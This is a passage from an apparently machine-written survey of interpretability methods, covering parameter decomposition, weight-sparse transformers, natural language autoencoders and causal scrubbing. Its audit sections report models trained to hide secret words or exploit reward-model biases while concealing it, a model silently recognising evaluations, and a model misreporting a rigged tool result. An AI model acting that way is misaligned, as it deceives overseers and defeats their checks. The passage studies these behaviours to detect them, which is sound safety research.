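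Some support comes from outside Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges's team work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. On questions like the one about Dallas, small sets of neurons handled single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer.

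### Reasons for doubt

Most of the field has not accepted this argument. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the need to move beyond neurons as the current consensus. Cammarata's figures come from an informal essay whose thesis he calls a working hypothesis, and they depend on what a person counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against treating the number as precise.

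Even if each neuron responded to only one feature, the model could still use superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, for instance if the model represents features nonlinearly. Explaining polysemantic neurons some other way therefore removes an argument for superposition but doesn't refute it. Features could still overlap in the residual stream, as Linsefors expects.

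Neurons also cover only the MLPs, and attention layers have no equivalent units.

### Splitting a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition works on attention and MLP layers alike. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece computes how far the input x points along v_c and writes that multiple of u_c. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

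The same matrix can be split in many ways. The two-by-two identity matrix, for example, equals both

(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

and

½ (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½ (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

If every input is (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one piece for each input, while the second always needs both. In the second split, one piece alone would turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), and the other would turn it into (0.5, −0.5). Parameter decomposition looks for splits like the first, in which few pieces matter on any one input.

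The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), split the whole network at once. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes APD as training components to add up to the original weights and keeping only the few with the highest attribution on each batch of examples. Each component was as large as the network itself, so a network with 28 million weights would need 28 million numbers per component, compared with 3,840 for a rank-one piece of a 768-by-3,072 matrix.

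*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, switched to rank-one pieces. It trains a second network to predict each piece's causal importance g_c, from 0 to 1, on the current input. During training, SPD multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays fully on and a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training rewards both keeping the output the same under these changes and predicting low importance values, so a piece should get a high value only if the model needs it.

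Christensen and Smith applied SPD to a two-layer model trained to perform induction. It found a single piece in each query and key matrix, as one would expect from the two-step circuit. The second layer's value matrix needed 11 pieces, presumably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. They also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing a piece specific to "Woods" in the first MLP layer made "golf" much less likely, but the model could still name Woods as golf's most famous athlete. With only two sentences, however, most of the model goes unused, and training can write new computations into the unused pieces, so they changed the training to discourage this.

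### Choosing the worst ablation

Random changes can miss pieces that matter together. Suppose 100 pieces have importance 0. Half raise the right answer's logit by 1 each and half lower it by 1 each, so their effects cancel. Setting them all to random strengths typically moves the logit by about 3, but an adversary could lower it by 50 by removing only the pieces that raise it.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary to SPD and called the result VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. The modified matrix is

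W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with each m_c between g_c and 1

Training tries random values of m_c and also uses gradient ascent to search for the values that change the model's output most. It then adjusts the decomposition so that those values change the output less. VPD also penalises pieces that are important too often, because one piece could otherwise combine several mechanisms that never occur on the same input.

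This stricter rule should prevent feature splitting. If many specialised copies replaced one general piece, and only one copy were called important on each input, turning on the others should change nothing. But they would all write in similar directions and make the output far too large. In Bushnaq and colleagues' tests, an eightfold increase in the number of available pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas in transcoders the number in use kept growing.

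### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of the pieces were used, and on average 205 were important at any one token position.

The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the fraction of training the original model had completed when its loss matched the decomposed model's.

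| Pieces left on | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Twelve per cent is a large loss of capability, but few results are better. The researchers cite an SAE with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at just one layer of GPT-4.

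An adversary given enough search steps can find sets of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruins the output. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but not complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit random noise in parts of the model that a prompt doesn't use. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

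Including an adversary in the search greatly changes the circuits that people find. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers searched without an adversary for the smallest set of pieces that predicts "her", they found six. These six seem to explain the prediction completely, with one path carrying the femaleness of "princess" forward and another detecting that a pronoun often follows "lost". They raised the probability to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could adjust the strengths of the other pieces. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack.

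Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem probably affects many published circuits, because most search methods remove everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. The six pieces matter and include the strongest paths in the larger graph, but they don't explain how the model suppresses the other words it might have predicted.

### Attention behaviours that span several heads

The pieces of an attention matrix can extend across all the heads in a layer. In the small model's second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. VPD found one query piece and one key piece behind this behaviour, each important on more than 96% of tokens. Their interaction favours recent tokens in several heads, and removing it from the attention scores eliminated most of the attention to recent tokens in all of those heads.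 The heads appear to copy mostly different information from those tokens.

The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, which helps the heads find where a clause or bracket began. In a third behaviour, a query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only if "it" or "there" came earlier, because the matching key pieces respond to those words. So a single head takes part in several behaviours, each of which involves several heads. This is a reason for caution about circuits that treat whole heads as units, such as the one for IOI.

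### Editing a piece by hand

Each piece is part of the model's weights, so editing it changes the model directly. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons and replaced its u_c with the direction that raises the logit of "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, but it usually continued text normally after colons elsewhere.

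They compared this edit with LoRA fine-tuning. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit on both. The researchers chose emoticons because the model has several pieces that do little besides handle them. Editing by hand may still be useful when someone has few labelled examples or wants to know exactly what changed.

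### Attempts on larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one matrix from each of three larger models. A language model saw four texts on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
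|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Cao and colleagues argue that VPD struggles in deep models because it learns from changes in the final output, which many layers separate from the matrix. ASPD instead learns to reproduce the matrix's own output:

Wx ≈ Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

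It trains an SAE on the residual stream at the same time. The gate g_c is 1 when the SAE's feature c is active and 0 otherwise, so every piece has a matching feature.

But ASPD drops the requirements that made VPD attractive. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original weights, and it doesn't test whether inactive pieces can be removed in any combination. When Cao and colleagues tried adding such requirements, the results were mixed or worse. A high score in the table therefore shows that the pieces are readable but doesn't establish that they are the model's real mechanisms.

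Their editing experiments are better evidence for that. On Qwen-3-8B, they chose a feature from a separate SAE, removed the pieces that affected it most from the weights, and compared the change in that feature with the change in the others. With ASPD's pieces, the ratio of the two changes was 6.7 times what it was after removing random pieces. With VPD's pieces, it was 0.9 times. Even with ASPD, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5% of the change in the others, so the edits were far from specific to that feature.

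Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the IOI circuit. In S-inhibition head 8.6, removing one query piece and one key piece from the weights largely stopped the head from attending to the repeated name. Some pieces were too coarse. For example, an induction head had a piece for "token following a name", but the circuit requires "token following John".

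Sparse weight decomposition factors each weight matrix into two matrices that are mostly zeros, and uses the coordinates between them as units. It works on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B and needs less than 1% of the data used to train comparable transcoders. Cao and colleagues consider its units less interpretable.

### Training with most weights at zero

Another option is to train a model that needs no decomposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code in the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

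The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still does it well when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. At the same task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

The whole circuit for one task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing quote.

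The circuit that a model uses to close nested lists made one of its errors predictable. The choice between "]" and "]]" depends on an "open bracket" signal averaged over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Tests confirmed that it makes this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability.

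Gao and colleagues explained three circuits in detail, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think these models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. For a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

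To learn about existing dense models, they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They trained the sparse model to produce activations that, once translated, can replace the dense model's. These results are preliminary, and the sparse model could still learn a different mechanism from the dense model's, as a transcoder can.

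### Explaining one weight at a time

Finding small circuits for chosen tasks doesn't show that the rest of a sparse model is understandable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers to learn when each one matters. For each one, they set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function that picks out such tokens.

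To score the function, they restored the weight only at the tokens it picks out, then only at the other tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it at the chosen tokens leaves 0.0001 of that rise, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it at the other tokens leaves 0.0008, the recovery there is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its function picks out no more than half of all tokens.

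| Model | Passed on one new text sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the remaining weights have no reliable short description. Among weights in the sparse models that have a large effect on the loss, about a quarter have one. The reliable descriptions explain when a weight matters but not what it does.

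### Circuits that are readable but wrong

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori, who trained the short-story models in that table, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on three English tasks. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The circuits looked sensible, but further tests showed that they often did not match the full model.

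In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

The circuit for "he" and "she" includes an attention head that attends mainly to the name in the full model. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and works only because the remaining value nodes hardly respond to anything but names. Pruning also changes the meaning of other nodes, such as one that is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.

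Pruned circuits can also behave differently from the full model on new prompts. Drori searched for circuits using sentences with one male and one female name, where the model must choose "him" or "her" for the first person. A circuit can do this by finding the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. On sentences where both people have the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't rely on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that got nearly all of these sentences wrong.

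Normalisation explains part of this. Removing most of the model makes the residual stream smaller, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. A few nodes can then seem to have the effect of many. Holding the divisor at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in the larger of two sparse models, but worse in the smaller one.

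Drori mostly set removed activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had also shown that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damages its performance on the circuit's task. The nodes therefore probably matter, but this doesn't show that they do the same job in the circuit as in the full model.

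A researcher who works on parameter decomposition commented on Drori's post that circuits in that field have the same problem, and recommended random or adversarial ablation. The researcher suspects that recent work on neurons is affected too, but has not checked. Tigges and colleagues' test with weak activations is less vulnerable, because they chose what to remove by its strength rather than its effect on the answer. Drori's results are about the search for circuits and don't settle whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. Someone would need to repeat the comparison with a stricter search to find out whether sparse models still have much smaller circuits.

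## Having language models describe activations

Most of the methods so far produce a list of features, neurons or weights that someone still has to interpret. Another option is to insert an activation into a language model and ask the model what the activation contains. The answer comes in sentences, so it can express things that a single token can't, such as that a user seems to be a native Russian speaker, but it can also sound convincing when it is wrong.

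### Patching an activation into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, did this without training the model to read activations. To find out what a model represents at the end of the name "Alexander the Great", a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on a text that contains the name, and save the activation h at the name's last token.
2. If a different model will read h, convert it with a learned mapping.
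3. Run the reading model on a new prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X".
4. At the position of X, overwrite the activation with h and let the model continue.

As the researchers took h from later layers, the descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great. On twelve tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, patching did better than trained probes on six and about as well on five.

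The new prompt doesn't include the original text, so any details specific to that text must come from h. But the reading model can add knowledge of its own. If h encodes only Alexander's name, later layers can still supply the fact that he was a king of Macedon, and the output won't show whether h contained that fact.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Patching is also brittle, because an activation from a middle layer is unlike anything a model normally receives at its input. In *LatentQA*, first released in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) therefore trained a copy of the target model to answer questions about the target's activations. To create the training data, they gave the target model an instruction followed by an ordinary question, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", and saved the activations. Another language model wrote questions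 about the behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?", with the answer "Like a pirate". The 16,732 training examples covered 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 pieces of information supplied in the prompt.

The model reading the activations could simply recover the word "pirate" from the activations of the instruction. To prevent this, for some examples the researchers supplied only the activations from the question about the sky, which contain information about pirates only because attention heads moved it there.

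One experiment tested the reader on a model with a hidden instruction to play a famous person. When all 25 candidates were scientists, the reader's answers led to the right one 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4's guesses did, although GPT-4 saw the whole conversation. With a more varied list, the lead was 2.7 points.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a reader that could answer questions very unlike those in its training. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

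| Source of the activations | Example question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from LatentQA | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The system prompt |
| Seven classification datasets | "Is this sentiment positive?" | The dataset's labels |
| Ordinary text and chats | Which tokens came just before or after this? | The text itself |

An activation oracle receives an activation v at a placeholder token, where the software adds v to the existing activation h after rescaling it to the same length:

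h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 10), then h′ is (3, 9). Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The hardest tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal information. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word but never outputs it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The oracle was not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. On one of the three concealment tests, however, it did worse than a method that needs no activations, in which the model completes a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is".

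Oracles answer even when they have little evidence, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest a plausible answer. And a researcher has to think of the question before an oracle can answer it.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two models. The verbaliser is a copy of the target model that receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average of

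‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from activations and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the lists, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

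Both models then train together. Choosing words is a discrete step, which prevents gradients from passing from the reconstructor back through the text, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the lowest reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

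### What the loss does not require

This loss does not reward true descriptions. If the verbaliser wrote "teapot" whenever a text concerned Korean history, and the reconstructor learned what "teapot" stood for, the loss would be just as low. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares this to the problem with a model's written reasoning, which people may take as a report on a process merely because training made the two correlate.

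The text stays readable mainly because training starts from readable summaries, and a KL penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far. In some early runs without that start, the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose. To look for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the descriptions' bullet points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the exact wording carries little hidden information. But a paraphrase would keep any false statements in a description, so this test can't rule out codes made of them.

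*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. When Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. The same swap would be a useful check for such codes in any NLA.

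Better reconstruction doesn't always mean more useful text either. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 training steps. Every score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at mentioning the method behind a maths answer and at indicating when a book was written.

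### Results on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and evaluated them on five tests with known answers, such as a user's gender or occupation. Scores generally rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The Opus 4.6 NLA did best on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE, but the three training budgets differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of model sizes. The results show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that they contain information beyond the prompt, because a language model that simply read the prompt would probably do well on all five tests.

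Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models provide more interesting evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

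They also tested descriptions by editing them, using the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and steering the model along the difference. At the end of a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Changing the rabbit words to mouse words changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who asked for odd ones, because the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, since the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not reproduce on Anthropic's public API.

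### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looked for cases where a model recognized a test without saying so. The researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description suggested that the model was being evaluated. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive coding, but under 1% on ordinary conversations with users.

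Nobody can check these figures against what the model represents, so the researchers tested whether the rate moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards recognising a test raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven. These results support comparisons between conditions, but the absolute rates mean less because describing 100 tokens instead of 50 would flag more responses.

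### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The most demanding test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. The agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned that these were documented reward-model biases.

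Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. But when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, search alone worked well and adding an NLA didn't improve the results.

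Several choices made the task easier than a real audit. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and NLA descriptions from a later layer didn't mention reward models. They also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which may favour NLAs. Even with these advantages, the agents failed in at least 85% of runs.

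### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text. For the carrot poem, one description included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the poem. A reader can easily catch these errors by checking the prompt, but a false claim about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true.

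Dingeto's independent audit of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B suggests why. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Dingeto replaced specific claims with false ones, only about 2% of the 1,517 replacements made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Still, a good reconstruction score mostly reflects the gist of a text and is weak evidence for any particular name or number.

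Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved the accuracy of the descriptions by adding 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they used this scoring throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### Guesses that do not need the activation

A description can be true and still reveal nothing about the model's internal state. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared the earlier methods with a model that saw only the original text and the question. These are the average scores on six kinds of factual question:

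| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The researchers then trained the target model on facts about invented people that were not in the reader's training data. Both methods scored zero. In the reverse experiment, only the reader was trained on the facts, and it often included them in its descriptions anyway. The researchers started the misaligned Haiku's NLA from the misaligned model, so the NLA's mentions of reward-model bias might come from what the verbaliser had already learned rather than from the activation it was reading.

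The text-only comparison is the most important check, and the model that reads the text should be a strong one. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the document, which suggests that the descriptions revealed something the model couldn't readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8 inferred these things from the documents much better than Qwen3-8B did. (Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper, so this test is not fully independent.)

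Another check is to insert an activation from an unrelated prompt. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the activation. When comparing two versions of a model, researchers can subtract one version's activation from the other's on the same prompt, which removes much of what the prompt contributes to both. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to such differences and recovered the secret word for most of the word-hiding models it tested.

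### Cost

At 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s.

Researchers describe the activations at only a sample of tokens, so they can miss what they are looking for. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, recognition of the test appeared less often in the sampled descriptions than in the model's own words. Researchers can easily check the sampling by comparing these two rates.

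Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text before describing them. Averaging helped detect passages in which the model had made up a result, as long as the stretch was no longer than the passage. It made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mostly at the start of a response. Researchers should therefore test averaging on a known example of the behaviour first. Simpler methods, such as a probe or a direct question to the model, are also worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues found that simple prompting worked well for detecting hallucinations.

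### Content without mechanism

A description covers what an activation contains, but not how the model computed the activation or which later steps use it. The J-lens at least ties each direction to its average effect on the output, while the verbaliser is itself a large network that nobody has reverse engineered.

One audit shows how to fill this gap. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and they referred to deception only at the misreported number. The evidence for how the model reached its answer came from an attribution graph, in which features for "ends with 91" on the original problem influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

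Knowing the content may not help predict behaviour either. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which NLAs and several other activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A researcher can test a specific edit by making it and running the model again.

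## Testing whether an explanation is right

The easiest way to test an explanation is to use it to predict what the model will do on new inputs. Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit that their sparse model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. But dense models made the same mistake, and nobody knows whether they use the same circuit. Interventions are a stricter test, particularly if researchers write down the expected result first. Otherwise they can try many layers and strengths and report only the ones that worked. In a still stricter test, researchers swap one variable between two runs and check whether the model produces the specific output that the explanation implies. In the strictest of these tests, they also replace everything that shouldn't matter, if the explanation is right, with values from random inputs.

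### Swapping variables between runs

An example from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) can illustrate the last two tests. A network receives three whole numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is above 3. A researcher thinks that unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, and a later unit D combines the results. The researcher also thinks that unit C and the third number don't matter.

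On the base input, (1, 2, 7), the answer is no. The researcher runs the network on the base again, but replaces A's activation with the one from a source input, say (8, 0, 4). In the proposed algorithm, A is now true and B is still false, so the network should answer yes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two give the same answer. If the network and the algorithm agree under every matching intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

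Swaps can show that an explanation is wrong even when it fits all of the network's ordinary behaviour. Suppose A actually checks both numbers and the network ignores B, but the network still gets every input right. If the base is (1, 6, 7) and A's activation comes from (2, 0, 4), the researcher's algorithm outputs yes, because B is still true, but the network outputs no.

Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small network with 81 possible inputs and two intermediate variables. Even a network this small allows 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each variable. They could check every combination, but researchers who study language models have to sample.

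### How a false algorithm can pass

Variables in a trained model rarely sit in one unit. Distributed alignment search therefore trains a rotation φ of the activation and swaps some of the rotated coordinates:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always give different activations and that some activation produces each possible output. φ can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from their activations and, after the swap, returns an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In the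 three-number example, the false account of B could pass every swap because φ would compute what the account wrongly says B computes.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on IOI, the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm first checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible φ, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

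The maps failed on prompts containing names that were not in the training prompts, so testing on new names is an obvious safeguard. Rotations also gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, though it was sometimes higher. But allowing only rotations assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, which is not always true.

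### Replacing everything that should not matter

Interchange interventions test the variables that an explanation names. Causal scrubbing also tests what it leaves out. For the three-number network, a simplified version goes as follows:

1. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activation with its value on a random input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. Replace B's activation with its value on a random input whose second number is also above 3, such as (0, 9, 1).
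4. Replace C's activation with its value on any random input.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, and measure the average performance over many inputs.

If the explanation is right, performance shouldn't change. The full algorithm works backwards from the output and applies the same rule at every step, so one run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

Redwood Research applied this test to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. An explanation scores 100% if the model's loss under the test matches that of the intact model, and 0% if it matches the loss with shuffled labels. An explanation of what three attention heads compute scored 88% when it also detailed how two of them do it, 84% when it detailed only the third, and 72% when it detailed all three. The more specific an explanation is, the more activations the test replaces, so a vague explanation can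 outscore a specific one.

For induction in a two-layer model, the standard two-step account recovered 35% of performance. A revised version, which let the heads match three tokens instead of one and added some other paths, recovered 86%. Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability, and also thinks that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another commenter reported that the account of modular addition held up well under the same kind of test.

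Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong explanation. If no test input has 4 as its first number, the method can't distinguish a unit that checks whether that number is above 3 from one that checks whether it is above 4. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out a component that works against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

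### Many circuits, one score

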